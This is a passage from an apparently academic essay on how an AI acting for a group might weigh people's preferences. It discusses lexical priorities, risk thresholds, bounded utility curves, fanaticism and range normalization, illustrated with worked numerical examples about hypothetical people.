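The money's share of the score is 1/(M + 1), which is 0.1 when M is 9 and 0.001 when M is 999. No finite M makes Clara's preference for the forest lexical, because she would still give up any share of the forest smaller than 1/M for all the money. As M grows without limit, the money's share approaches 0 and her score approaches s. Equalizing the variance has the same effect, because the standard deviation of her utility also grows in proportion to M.

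Suppose a group has to decide ten yes-or-no issues, one of which is whether the forest stands. Everyone except Clara cares equally about all ten, so each issue moves their scores by 0.1. The forest moves Clara's score by 1, and the other nine issues move it by 0. It takes ten opponents to tie with her on the forest and eleven to outvote her. She has a preference on each of the other nine issues, but the AI would not use it even to break a tie if everyone else were evenly split.

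Clara has as much total influence as any other person, but all of it goes to one issue. Some companies elect directors in a similar way, letting a shareholder give all her votes to one candidate. The aggregation method treats Clara exactly like someone who cares about the forest and has no opinion on anything else. If another person has the opposite overriding value, their influence cancels out Clara's. If ten people share Clara's value, it takes 101 opponents to outvote them.

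Counting for ten on one issue does not give Clara a veto. She would refuse any risk to the forest for the sake of money, but the shared objective weighs that risk against other people's gains. A 1% chance of losing the whole forest lowers her expected score by 0.01, so any gain of more than 0.01 to somebody else outweighs it. For Ana, whose range is 1,000 units, that means more than 10 units. For Ben, if he has nothing yet, slightly more than a tenth of a unit is enough. The certain loss of the forest lowers Clara's score by 1. If a million people each gained a ten-thousandth of their range from felling it, their gains would total 100, a hundred times her loss.

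Whether this overrides Clara's beliefs depends on what her value covers. If she refuses only to trade the forest for money for herself, her preferences imply nothing about how much other people should sacrifice for it. If she believes that no gain to anyone could justify felling it, the AI does override her, though no more than it overrides anyone else on the losing side.

### Absolutist theories and absolutist people

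Eleven opponents sufficed because each of them had a tenth of their range at stake. When opponents have a much smaller part of their range at stake, Clara can outweigh an enormous number of them. Similarly, in the example from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Sophie's 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying outweighs her 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism. Saving her family changes the utilitarian score by one part in four billion, so the ban prevails unless her credence in it is below about one in four billion.

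If we replace Sophie's theories with people, one absolutist outweighs almost four billion bounded utilitarians. This result depends on scaling everyone's utility over all conceivable outcomes. If the scale covered only the two options, lying and not lying, the lie would change each utilitarian's score by 1, and two utilitarians would outvote the absolutist.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the example as a reason to equalize the variance instead. That reduces the influence of someone like Clara if about half the options destroy the forest, but increases it if few do. When one option in 10,000 destroys the forest, the standard deviation of her score is 0.01, so losing the forest counts for 100 standard deviations. For someone whose utility is spread evenly from worst to best, the whole range is about 3.5 standard deviations.

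Their second example concerns a near-absolutist theory, on which a lie is wrong unless it brings a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. The decision-maker has 0.0001% credence in this theory and is otherwise a utilitarian. The natural way to compare the two theories is to assume that they agree on the value of saving a life. The expected badness of the lie is then equivalent to losing 10^94 lives, so she may not lie even to save billions of people. The near-absolutist theory dominates even without range normalization, because both theories use a saved life as their unit and the near-absolutist theory weighs a lie at 10^100 of those units. An AI that measured everyone's preferences in one ordinary good would have the same problem with a person who demanded an astronomical amount of it.

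These examples are about moral theories, and people differ from theories in two relevant ways. The first concerns fairness. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the objection that a theory with high stakes might deserve more influence, because one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection doesn't apply to people, so the case for an equal say is stronger for Clara and Ben than for Sophie's two theories. Fairness can also count against a person with overriding values. The three philosophers suggest that it might be unfair to let someone with extremely strong preferences have an enormous influence on the group, and that one might scale such preferences down.

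People also differ from theories because only theories are weighted by credence. Sophie can limit the influence of absolutism by becoming more confident that it is false, but an AI that counts everyone equally can't give Clara less weight just because it thinks she is probably mistaken about the forest.

### Keeping the priority in the shared objective

The AI could instead adopt the second ranking in the table, with the forest in the first entry and everyone's other interests in the second. It would then never trade any part of the forest for anything else. But the second entry matters only when two options are exactly equal in the first, and under uncertainty they almost never are. If Ben needs medicine and the delivery van has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a forest fire, the AI would leave him without the medicine. Since nearly everything people do slightly changes the chance of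 a fire, the AI would make nearly every choice based on the forest alone, and a million people's other interests would almost never affect what it does.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolutist moral theories in 2006. They asked whether an absolutist may kill a skier who is a mortal threat to several people when it is uncertain whether he threatens them intentionally. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extended the argument to every theory that gives some considerations infinitely more weight than others. He uses Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court is never completely certain of guilt, so her view needs a rule for defendants who have some probability p of being innocent.

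If any probability of innocence above zero forbids punishment, the court can never convict anyone. If only certainty of innocence forbids it, the prohibition almost never applies. Likewise, an AI that protected the forest only when its destruction was certain would accept a 99.99% risk of destroying it in exchange for a large enough benefit.

The remaining possibility is a threshold below which benefits can justify a risk and above which nothing can. Suppose the threshold is 1% and two independent projects each carry a 0.9% risk to the forest. Each is permissible if its benefits are large enough, whether or not the other goes ahead. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8%, which is forbidden. A hundred such projects carry a risk of about 60%. Huemer objects that this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, then doing both is right.

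The same difficulty arises when the overriding aim is to produce something. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each one's probability of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. The donor should support both artists if she thinks of this as a single gift, but if she thinks of it as two gifts, each is a mistake.

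### Replies to the problem of risk

Defenders of overriding values could apply the threshold to a whole series of acts. The second project would then be wrong because the first had already used up most of the permitted risk. Huemer answers that this would abolish criminal courts. Let the threshold be 1% again, and suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million convictions, they have almost certainly punished somebody innocent. He also asks whose acts belong to the series. If other people's acts count, every conviction raises the standard of proof for the next jury. If they don't, a juror who has already convicted someone on slightly weaker evidence needs stronger evidence than the juror beside her. A single AI that makes all of a group's decisions avoids the question of whose acts to count, but it would soon use up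 its permitted risk and then be as restricted as if it had no threshold.

Some defenders would limit the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. Many trials could then go ahead, because each defendant faces only a small chance of wrongful punishment. Huemer tests this with a soldier in a just war who can end it in three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all civilians and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated forbids only the first option, which is clearly the least bad.

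Another response relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as an unintended side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm intentionally is not. If the absolute ban covers only intended harm, people might be able to comply with certainty, because they know what they intend. Huemer doubts that anyone can rule out unconscious intentions, although the ban could be limited to conscious ones. His main objection is that someone can intentionally harm a person without being sure that the person is innocent, so defenders of the doctrine still have to specify how likely innocence must be for the harm to be wrong.

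Other philosophers have revised decision theory itself. Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Smith credits him with combining lists of utilities with a rule that lets people ignore sufficiently small risks. The lists solve the problem of the three drugs, and the rule allows Ben to have his medicine. But if "small" means improbable, many small risks can still add up to a large one. Smith therefore proposes that people ignore a risk when the event would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. If two events would each be highly abnormal, it would also be highly abnormal for at least one of them to happen, so ignorable risks do not add up in the same way.

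This might help an AI less than it would help a court. A conviction based on strong testimony is wrong only if something strange has happened, such as several witnesses making the same mistake. But many of the risks an AI would weigh have known frequencies, such as a side effect that affects one patient in a million. A particular patient could be that one without anything abnormal happening, so it is unclear whether the AI could ignore the risk, however small.

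Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If the certain loss of something has a large but finite weight W, a probability p of losing it has weight p × W. Justice or rights could still outweigh everything except extreme benefits, and risks would add up without paradox. Applying this to Clara requires a finite M, and nothing in her preferences helps to choose it. To give her all the money she could get, the AI would accept almost a 0.1% risk to the forest at M = 1,000, and almost a 0.0001% risk at M = 1,000,000. She rejects both trades and would reject the corresponding trade at any other M. A larger M also gives her less influence over everything else, because the money's share of her score is 1/(M + 1).

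## Calculations: capping utility or bending it into a bounded curve

Ordinary numbers can represent Ana's preferences but not Clara's, so an AI can cap Ana's utility or pass it through a bounded curve directly. Ana and Ben are again competing for 1,000 units. Her utility is still x for x units, and his is still 1 − exp(−y/10) for y units. For comparison, range normalization over this stock gives Ana about 954 units and Ben about 46.

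### A cap at 100 units

Suppose the AI treats every amount above 100 units as equally good for Ana and divides her capped utility by 100, so that her score runs from 0 to 1. If she gets x units and Ben gets the rest, the shared objective is:

total = min(x, 100)/100 + 1 − exp(−(1,000 − x)/10)

Each of Ana's first 100 units adds 0.01 to the total, far more than it would add if it went to Ben, who already has at least 900. Any unit beyond those would add nothing to Ana's score but a little to Ben's, so the AI gives Ana 100 units and Ben 900.

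Ben can barely use most of his share. His score is already 0.993 at 50 units, and the other 850 raise it by less than 0.007, with the last unit adding less than 10^−40. But once Ana has reached her cap, another unit adds nothing to her score, so anyone who would gain even slightly from it outranks her. The cap then gives everyone else's interests the same kind of priority over Ana's that Clara gave the forest over money.

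The choice of cap also determines the division. For any cap up to about 954 units, Ana's share equals the cap, so she gets 50 units if the cap is 50 and 500 if it is 500.

A cap can also make the AI indifferent to waste. Suppose Dora replaces Ben and has the same preferences and cap as Ana. The AI could give each of them 100 units and destroy the other 800, for a total utility of 2. Giving Ana 900 and Dora 100 would be better for Ana and no worse for Dora, but the total would still be 2. On a computer, this can happen with Ben too, because standard double-precision arithmetic rounds his utility to exactly 1 once he has more than about 375 units. A program would therefore rate giving him 900 units the same as giving him 400 and destroying 500.

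The AI could break such ties by comparing uncapped utilities. That would prevent the waste, but with exact arithmetic Ben would still get his 900 units, because a gain of 10^−40 means the options are not tied.

### A curve that levels off

A bounded curve avoids both problems, because more is always better for Ana. For example, the curve x/(x + 100) gives her a score of 0.5 at 100 units and 0.91 at 1,000, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

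When Ana has x units, one more adds about 100/(x + 100)² to her score. When Ben has y units, one more adds about 0.1 × exp(−y/10) to his. Both amounts shrink as the person gets more, so the total score is highest when the two amounts are equal. With 1,000 units to divide, this happens when Ana has about 930 and Ben about 70. Ana's score is then 0.90 and Ben's is 0.999, and another unit would add roughly 0.00009 to either score.

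The 100 in the formula is the curve's midpoint, the amount at which Ana's score is halfway to its limit. It sets the range of amounts over which changes in her holding noticeably affect her score. The table shows how much her score rises when her holding doubles.

| Change in Ana's holding | Midpoint 10 | Midpoint 100 | Midpoint 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 | 0.167 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
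| From 100 to 200 | 0.043 | 0.167 | 0.010 |
| From 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.167 |

With a midpoint of 100, Ana's increase from 10,000 to 20,000 units counts for no more than Ben's gain from the first twentieth of a unit. With a midpoint of 10,000, it counts for more than Ben's first unit, but Ana's preferences over small amounts have almost no influence.

The midpoint matters little when the AI divides 1,000 units between Ana and Ben, because Ben is easily satisfied. Ana gets 910 units with a midpoint of 10, 930 with a midpoint of 100 and 941 with a midpoint of 1,000. But with only 20 units to divide, she gets about 8 with a midpoint of 10 and none with a midpoint of 100. Her preferences give no reason to choose one midpoint over another, because her utility is a straight line and has no natural scale.

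### The cost in gambles

Ana can choose between 100 units for certain and a 50% chance of 1,000. The gamble is worth 500 units to her, so she takes it. The AI scores 1,000 units at 0.91, which gives the gamble an expected score of 0.45. The certain 100 units score 0.50, so the AI picks them for her. It would choose the gamble only if the probability of winning were above 55%, whereas Ana's threshold is 10%. Raising the prize lowers the AI's threshold only slightly, and never below 50%.

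The cap distorts this choice more. It scores the sure 100 units at 1 and the gamble at 0.5, and it would rank the sure 100 units above even a 99.9% chance of 1,000.

Suppose the AI acts for a hundred people like Ana. It can give each of them 100 units, or toss one coin and give everyone 1,000 on heads and nothing on tails. All hundred prefer the toss. With the curve, the toss has an expected total of 45.5 and the sure option totals 50, so the AI picks the sure option against everyone's preference, which violates ex ante Pareto. Concern for equality can't justify this choice, because everyone gets the same amount whichever way the coin lands.

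A better-designed curve would not solve the problem. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, gives a proof that covers every rising curve whose slope keeps falling. His subject is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but the mathematics is the same. On any such curve, a loss lowers the score by more than an equal gain raises it, so a slightly larger gain can still count for less than the loss. With a midpoint of 100, for example, the AI prefers a sure 100 units for Ana to an even chance of 50 or 190, although the gamble averages 120.

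Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, provides a way to measure how badly the two devices override her. The measure is the largest gap in score between two gambles where everyone finds the first at least as good as the second but the shared objective scores the first lower. Nascimento proves that half this gap is the distance between the shared objective and the nearest weighted sum of people's own utilities.

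If only Ana is affected and the prizes run from 0 to 1,000 units, she is indifferent between a sure 232 units and a 23.2% chance of 1,000, but the curve scores them 0.70 and 0.21. That gap of 0.49 is the curve's largest between options she values equally. The cap's largest is 0.9, between a sure 100 units, which it scores at 1, and a 10% chance of 1,000, which it scores at 0.1. By this measure, the cap departs from her preferences almost twice as much as the curve does. Raising the curve's midpoint to 10,000 would shrink its largest gap to 0.002, because the curve would be nearly a straight line between 0 and 1,000 units. But all 1,000 units would then add only 0.09 to her score.

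The errors are reversed for losses. If the curve also levels off for large losses, so that losing x units scores −x/(x + 100), a sure loss of 100 scores −0.50 and a 50% risk of losing 1,000 scores −0.45. The AI would choose the 50% risk for Ana, though she would much rather lose the 100.

The AI's choices also depend on what Ana already has. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a choice between a great benefit that arrives only if humanity's past was great and a small benefit that arrives only if it was mediocre. Similarly, suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that Ana owns 10,000 units and a 10% chance that she owns nothing. It can send her 1,000 units that arrive only if she is rich, or 10 that arrive only if she is poor. The larger gift has an expected score of 0.0008 and the smaller one 0.009, so the AI chooses a 10% chance of delivering 10 units over a 90%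 chance of delivering 1,000.

If the AI ignored her holdings and applied the curve afresh to each decision, ten gifts of 100 units would add 5 to the total, while one gift of 1,000 would add 0.91. Over enough decisions her score would have no limit, which is what the curve is meant to prevent. An AI that uses a curve therefore has to keep records. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about an assistant that buys desserts for a household. To treat the members fairly over time, it has to remember who got their favourite last week.

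### Bounding the total instead

This doesn't affect Ben, because his own utility function is bounded. The conflict with ex ante Pareto arises for Ana because the AI replaces her utility function with a bounded one.

But even a group of Bens has an unbounded total if the group can keep growing. Kosonen shows that an objective that passes the total of everyone's wellbeing through a bounded curve always violates ex ante Pareto.

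For example, suppose the AI scores total wellbeing T with the curve T/(T + 100). Ana can have 1 point of wellbeing for certain, or 3 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If she is the only person, the sure point scores 0.010 and the gamble scores 0.015 on average, so the AI chooses the gamble, as she would. Now add a thousand people who will each have 1 point if the same coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, whatever the AI chooses. On heads, the total is already so high that Ana's two extra points raise the score by only 0.0002. On tails, losing her one point lowers it by 0.01. The AI now chooses the sure point, although Ana still prefers the gamble and the choice affects nobody else.

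Kosonen's general proof uses a coin toss that adds a fixed amount to Alice's wellbeing on heads and subtracts the same amount on tails. If the AI found the toss at least as good as leaving Alice alone, however high the total, each equal step up in the total would add at least as much to the score as the step before, so the score would have no upper limit. A bounded AI must therefore refuse the toss at some sufficiently high total and, by the same reasoning, favour it at some sufficiently low one. Alice's own attitude to the toss doesn't depend on other people's wellbeing, so the AI departs from her view in at least one of these situations, whether she likes the toss, dislikes it or doesn't care.

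### Protection from fanaticism and exaggeration

The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that bounds protect against fanaticism. If Ana's score cannot exceed 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous prize for her adds at most a billionth to the total, so the AI would no longer sacrifice a million people for it. This reason doesn't depend on the theorems against unbounded utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post in favour of bounded utility functions, concedes that one proof for bounded utility has limited use because it assumes an infinite sequence of bets, which nobody has time to make.

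The protection is incomplete. In Kosonen's example, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to help a vast number of orphans by magic. Someone with a bounded utility function would still pay something for a tiny chance that the promise is true, and could lose a great deal if the stranger kept coming back. The bounds also have to be fairly tight, because an enormous finite bound permits nearly the same choices as no bound. The main alternative is to ignore very small probabilities, but Kosonen finds that this violates ex ante Pareto too, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either protection.

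Bounds also limit what people can gain by exaggerating. If Ana multiplies all her reported utilities by ten, the effect is the same as lowering her midpoint from 100 to 10, because 10x/(10x + 100) equals x/(x + 10). She gets about 21 fewer units by lying when there are 1,000 to divide between her and Ben, but 8 more when there are only 20. No multiplier gets her more than about 941 of the 1,000 units, and nothing she claims can outweigh somebody else's loss of a full point.

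A cap on reported utility makes exaggeration backfire. If Ana multiplies her reports by ten, she reaches a cap of 100 after 10 units, and Ben gets the other 990. But she can gain by understating her utility. If she divides her reports by nine, she reaches the cap at 900 units and receives all of them. Setting the cap in units of the resource, as in the original calculation, prevents this.

### Bending after taking expectations

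So far the AI has applied the cap or the curve to each outcome and then averaged. It could instead work out Ana's expected utility for each option and apply the cap or the curve to that number. The order makes a large difference to her choice between 100 units and the coin toss for 1,000:

| Method | Sure 100 units | 50% chance of 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own utility | 100 | 500 | Gamble |
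| Cap each outcome, then average | 1 | 0.50 | Sure 100 |
| Average, then cap | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| Bend each outcome, then average | 0.50 | 0.45 | Sure 100 |
| Average, then bend | 0.50 | 0.83 | Gamble |

If the AI bends each person's expected utility, it ranks all gambles that affect only Ana as she does, because the curve always rises. It also satisfies ex ante Pareto for the group, since an option that gives everyone a higher expected utility raises every term in the sum. The post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends averaging before bending for the reason stated in its title.

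But the AI's choices for the group now violate independence. Suppose it can give 1,000 units to either Ana or Dora, and it uses the same curve for both women. Each option scores 0.91, so independence requires a coin toss between the options to be exactly as good as either. But the toss gives each woman an expected 500 units, so the AI scores it at 0.83 + 0.83 = 1.67. It therefore prefers the toss to giving each of them 400 units for certain, which scores 1.60. After the toss, it would rank 400 units each far above the result, whoever won.

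No adjustment to the curve removes this conflict. Pietro Cibinel notes that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance together require ranking options by a sum of people's own utilities. Statewise dominance is the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every situation and better in some. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may reasonably reject independence, because a coin toss is fairer than handing a prize to one person. This is a good defence of preferring the toss to giving Ana everything, but it is less convincing when the AI could give both women 400 units.

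Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by maximizing rewards, face the same choice of order when a system serves several users. A weighted sum of the users' rewards cannot account for fairness or aversion to risk, and *FairDICE* (2025) describes growing interest in nonlinear objectives for this reason. Fan and colleagues use Nash welfare, which for two users is the square root of the product of their rewards. In one of their examples, one system gives a reward of 1 to a randomly chosen user and 0 to the other, while a second system always gives both slightly less than 0.5. If Nash welfare is calculated from each user's average reward, the random system scores higher. But one user gets nothing in every run of that system, so the Nash welfare of each run is zero. Fan and colleagues therefore calculate welfare for each run and then average the results.

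This choice makes the computation harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can in general come arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Efficient methods do exist for maximizing the Nash welfare of average rewards.

Bending the average also weakens the protection from fanaticism. Suppose Ben has 50 units and Ana has none. The AI could use Ben's 50 units to give Ana a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^15 units. Her expectation would be a million units, which scores 0.9999 on the curve, while Ben's score would fall by only 0.993. The AI would therefore leave Ben with nothing for the sake of a gamble that will almost certainly fail. It would still refuse to sacrifice a million people, because Ana's score cannot rise by more than 1. Kosonen adds that averaging before bending also breaks continuity. A St Petersburg gamble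 has infinite expected utility, so even the smallest chance of playing one gets the highest possible score.

Even ex ante Pareto is guaranteed only for one decision at a time. Suppose Ana and Dora have 100 units each and somebody is about to toss a coin. After heads, the AI could leave their holdings alone or change them to 180 for Ana and 50 for Dora. After tails, the change would instead give Ana 50 and Dora 180. Making the change after either result would give each woman an expectation of 115 units, so both want the AI to adopt this plan. Before the toss the AI also prefers the plan, because it scores the plan at 1.07 and leaving things alone at 1. But after the toss no uncertainty is left, and the change scores only 0.98. The AI then leaves things alone, so each woman's expectation before the toss is 100 units instead of 115. Gustafsson proves that the same thing can happen with every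 curve of this kind.

The AI could commit to the plan before the toss and carry it out afterwards. Gustafsson objects that this makes its decisions depend on an arbitrary starting point, because one can always describe the problem as starting earlier. If each agent starts from its own first choice, two agents can still fail together. One that begins work after heads and another that begins after tails would both leave the women with 100 units each. Starting from the beginning of time would give all agents a common reference point, but it is unclear what people who might never have been born could have expected then. *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* suggests taking each person's expectation on the assumption that they exist. That would supply the missing expectations, but the AI would still have to decide which moment's expectations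 to use.

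## Calculations: choosing the two outcomes that fix the scale

A cap or a curve makes the AI more cautious about gains on Ana's behalf than she is. The AI can avoid this by leaving her utility a straight line and choosing only how much one unit adds to the shared objective. It then ranks every gamble that affects only her the same way she does. To choose the amount, it picks two outcomes and sets the difference in her utility between them to 1. These can be each person's own worst and best attainable outcomes, or two outcomes that are the same for everyone.

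### Scaling by what the AI can attain

With 1,000 units to divide, Ana's attainable outcomes run from nothing to 1,000 units, so each unit adds 0.001 to her score. Ben's utility already runs from 0 to almost 1. When he has y units, one more adds about 0.1 × exp(−y/10), and the AI should stop giving him units once this falls to Ana's 0.001. At that point exp(−y/10) = 0.01, so y = 10 × ln 100, or about 46. Ana gets the other 954. Her score is 0.954 and his is 0.99, so both are near the maximum of 1.

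In many decisions, Ana and Ben can't share so easily. Suppose Ben has 10 units, and the AI must accept or reject a project that would give Ana 20 units but take one from Ben. The project would raise Ana's score by 0.02 and lower Ben's by exp(−0.9) − exp(−1) = 0.039, so the AI rejects it. Ana would have to gain about 39 units for the AI to accept it.

If the AI could attain a million units, each would add only a millionth to Ana's score, and she would need a gain of over 38,000 units to outweigh the same loss. Her weight depends on the AI's estimate of what is possible, so she does better if the AI is pessimistic about growth and Ben does better if it is optimistic. The effect on the division of 1,000 units is smaller, because Ben soon has little left to gain. Even with a thousandth of her former weight, Ana gets 885 units.

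The lower end of the range matters too. If the AI could also take away 9,000 units that Ana already owns, her range would be 10,000 and each unit would count a tenth as much, even if the AI would never do so. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on combining moral theories, Stuart Armstrong writes that it is unclear why the worst outcome should matter and worries that counting it invites extortion.

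### Uncertainty about what is attainable

An AI rarely knows how much it will be able to produce. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the expected range, which is the average of the ranges in all possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the AI is almost certain that it has 1,000 units, but has a one-in-a-million credence that it will have a billion times as many. Ana's expected range is then about 1,000 + 10^−6 × 10^12 = 1,001,000 units, so this credence cuts her weight by a factor of about 1,000.

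Using the largest possible stock would cut it a billionfold. Armstrong replies to a critic that his range avoids this because it runs from the worst to the best expected utility of the policies the AI could follow. For Ana, this is again 1,001,000 units, since she could expect that much if the AI gave her everything.

The expected range may be infinite. If the AI gives probability 1/2^n to a stock of 2^n units for every n, Ana's expected range is infinite for the same reason as the expected payoff of the St Petersburg gamble, and she has no weight.

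The scale also depends on when the AI forms these probabilities. If it used its current beliefs, discovering that the extra resources don't exist would raise Ana's weight a thousandfold. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that a decision-maker with such a shifting scale would sometimes have to choose an option knowing it would later wish it had chosen another. To keep the scale stable, they use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities it starts from before it has any evidence. But the AI would then keep discounting Ana's gains a thousandfold because of resources it knows don't exist.

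A percentile is less sensitive to remote possibilities. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) study how much of its potential value humanity's future is likely to achieve. They set human extinction with no valuable successor to 0 and a "best feasible future", defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, to 1. If the AI set the top of Ana's range this way, it would ignore the one-in-a-million possibility and leave her range at 1,000 units. But if its credence in the larger stock rose from just below one in 10,000 to just above, her weight would fall a billionfold at once.

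### Which alternatives belong in the range?

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of range normalization. One measures each person's range of utilities over the menu, meaning the options that are feasible now, and the other measures it over every alternative possible in the setting. They recommend the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together, and for cases where utilities have no natural bounds. They recommend the wider set for public policy because it keeps a series of separate decisions consistent. They also warn that a planner who could choose a different set for each problem could justify almost any decision.

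One of their examples shows how much the choice matters. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans different prices for different customers, everyone will pay $30. When the scale is set by these two options, the ban moves every student from 1 to 0 and every adult from 0 to 1, so equal numbers of students and adults give a tie. The wider scale includes all prices from the cost of production, here zero, upwards. On that scale, the ban lowers each student's score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises each adult's from 0.25 to 0.33, so the total is higher without the ban.

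A wide set also lets an option that nobody would choose change the result, as plan Z did for Ruth and Omar. Kenneth Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* recounts. Gonczarowski and Segev respond by taking the range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. This removes plan Z, so the other two plans tie again.

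However, an option can be on the frontier even if the AI would never choose it. Suppose Ana shares the 1,000 units with two people like Ben. Scaling by the attainable range gives each of them 46 units and Ana 908. Now suppose the AI finds an option that gives Ana a million units and the other two nothing. This option scores 1 in total, while ordinary divisions score about 2, so the AI rejects it. But it is the best option for Ana, so it is on the frontier and makes her range a thousand times wider. As a result, when the AI divides the 1,000 units, it now gives the other two 115 each and Ana 770, which is 138 fewer than she got before.

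Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule can exclude such an option because it allows only options that everyone finds at least as good as what would happen without an agreement. If the two men would each have one unit without an agreement, they would both veto Ana's million, and her range would return to nearly 1,000. But to apply the rule, the AI needs to know what would happen without an agreement.

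Scaling over everything conceivable would prevent new discoveries from widening the range, but the formula would then fail for Ana. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that on many moral theories, an option's value depends on what else is available, so a conceivable option has no single value to include in the range.

### A reference range of 0 and 10 units

Suppose the two reference outcomes are receiving nothing and receiving 10 units, regardless of how much the AI can attain. Each unit then adds 0.1 to Ana's score. Ben's utility at 10 units is 0.632, so the AI divides all his utilities by 0.632, and his score can rise as high as 1/0.632 = 1.58.

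When Ben has y units, one more unit adds about 0.158 × exp(−y/10) to his score. This falls to 0.1 at 4.6 units, so Ben gets 4.6 units and Ana gets about 995. If the AI had a million units, Ben would still get 4.6. The AI's estimate of what is possible no longer affects Ana's weight.

The project that would give Ana 20 units and take one from Ben now passes easily. Her 20 units score 2.0, more than Ben could gain from any amount, and even 0.61 units would outweigh the loss of his tenth unit. Her score has no upper limit, so Ben is still exposed to fanaticism under the reference range. A one-in-a-billion chance of 16 billion units for Ana has an expected score of 1.6, which would justify taking everything from him. With the attainable range, no one-in-a-billion chance could add more than a billionth to her expected score.

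A wider reference range gives Ben more. He gets 23 units if the range runs from 0 to 100 units, and 46 if it runs from 0 to 1,000, the same as under the attainable range. Ana's straight-line utility gives no reason to prefer one range over another. Ben's utility has a natural scale, since he gets most of his satisfaction from roughly the first 20 units, but using that scale for both people would favor Ana.

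The method also gives enormous weight to anyone who barely cares about the difference between the two reference outcomes. Suppose a woman wants a piano that costs 100 units, and she values her first 10 units a thousandth as much as the piano. The method scores those 10 units as 1, so the piano scores 1,000, as much as 10,000 units for Ana.

This gives people a reason to lie. If Ana reports only half the true value of her first 10 units, every later unit counts double. Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalization can be immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

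### Poverty lines and dollars

The two reference outcomes can be so close together that only the value of one more unit (the marginal utility) matters. In 2021, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber proposed a rule of this kind that makes everyone's marginal utility equal at a poverty line.

If the poverty line is at 10 units, an extra unit counts the same for Ben as for Ana once Ben has 10. Ben values earlier units more and later units less, while Ana values all units equally, so the AI gives Ben exactly 10 units and Ana 990. Wherever the line is, Ben gets that amount if the total is large enough. The other divisions also correspond to poverty lines, at 46 units for scaling by the attainable range and at 4.6 for the reference range of 0 and 10. A poverty line at least makes the judgment explicit, because people can discuss how much Ben should have before his gains stop taking priority over Ana's.

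A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests a similar rule for moral theories, which would make one dollar equally valuable under each of them. Scaling by the range, by contrast, lets extremely remote possibilities determine what the decision-maker does. The commenter also notes that a theory might place almost no value on a dollar and would then get an enormous weight. Using a small share of everything one owns instead of a dollar would reduce this problem. A theory that places little value on resources is also unlikely to require many of them.

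Armstrong objects that the value of a dollar reflects only a theory's local properties, so two nearly identical utility functions can get very different weights. The commenter replies that most actual decisions concern small changes, and that diminishing returns connect the value of a dollar to the value of larger amounts.

The choice of good used as the measure also matters, as Peitler and Schlag prove for consumer surplus, a standard measure in economics that counts each dollar equally no matter who gains it. Suppose Ruth would pay $3 for a loaf of bread and Omar only 50 cents, and the AI can give Ruth a loaf or give Omar $2. If a dollar counts the same for both, the AI should give Ruth the loaf, because it is worth $3 to her. But Omar values $2 as much as four loaves, so the AI should give him the money if a loaf counts the same for both. In the monopolist's case, adding up consumer surplus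 in dollars favors the ban by $82,500 to $71,250, the opposite of the result on the wider zero-one scale.

The commenter later found a more serious flaw. If a theory has diminishing returns and the decision-maker spends less on it, its next dollar becomes more valuable. Setting that dollar equal to the other theories' lowers the theory's weight, so the decision-maker spends even less on it, until it gets nothing. Suppose the AI resets the scale after every decision, using whatever Ben has at the time. If he and Ana count equally, any division between them stays the same. But if he counts for nine tenths as much as she does, as a less credible moral theory would, each reset takes about 1.05 units from him. Starting from 46 units, he has nothing after 44 resets. A fixed poverty line avoids this spiral because it doesn't change with how much he has. The commenter still considers the dollar rule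 reasonable for learning people's values, but not for weighing moral theories.

### How the reference point picks the winner

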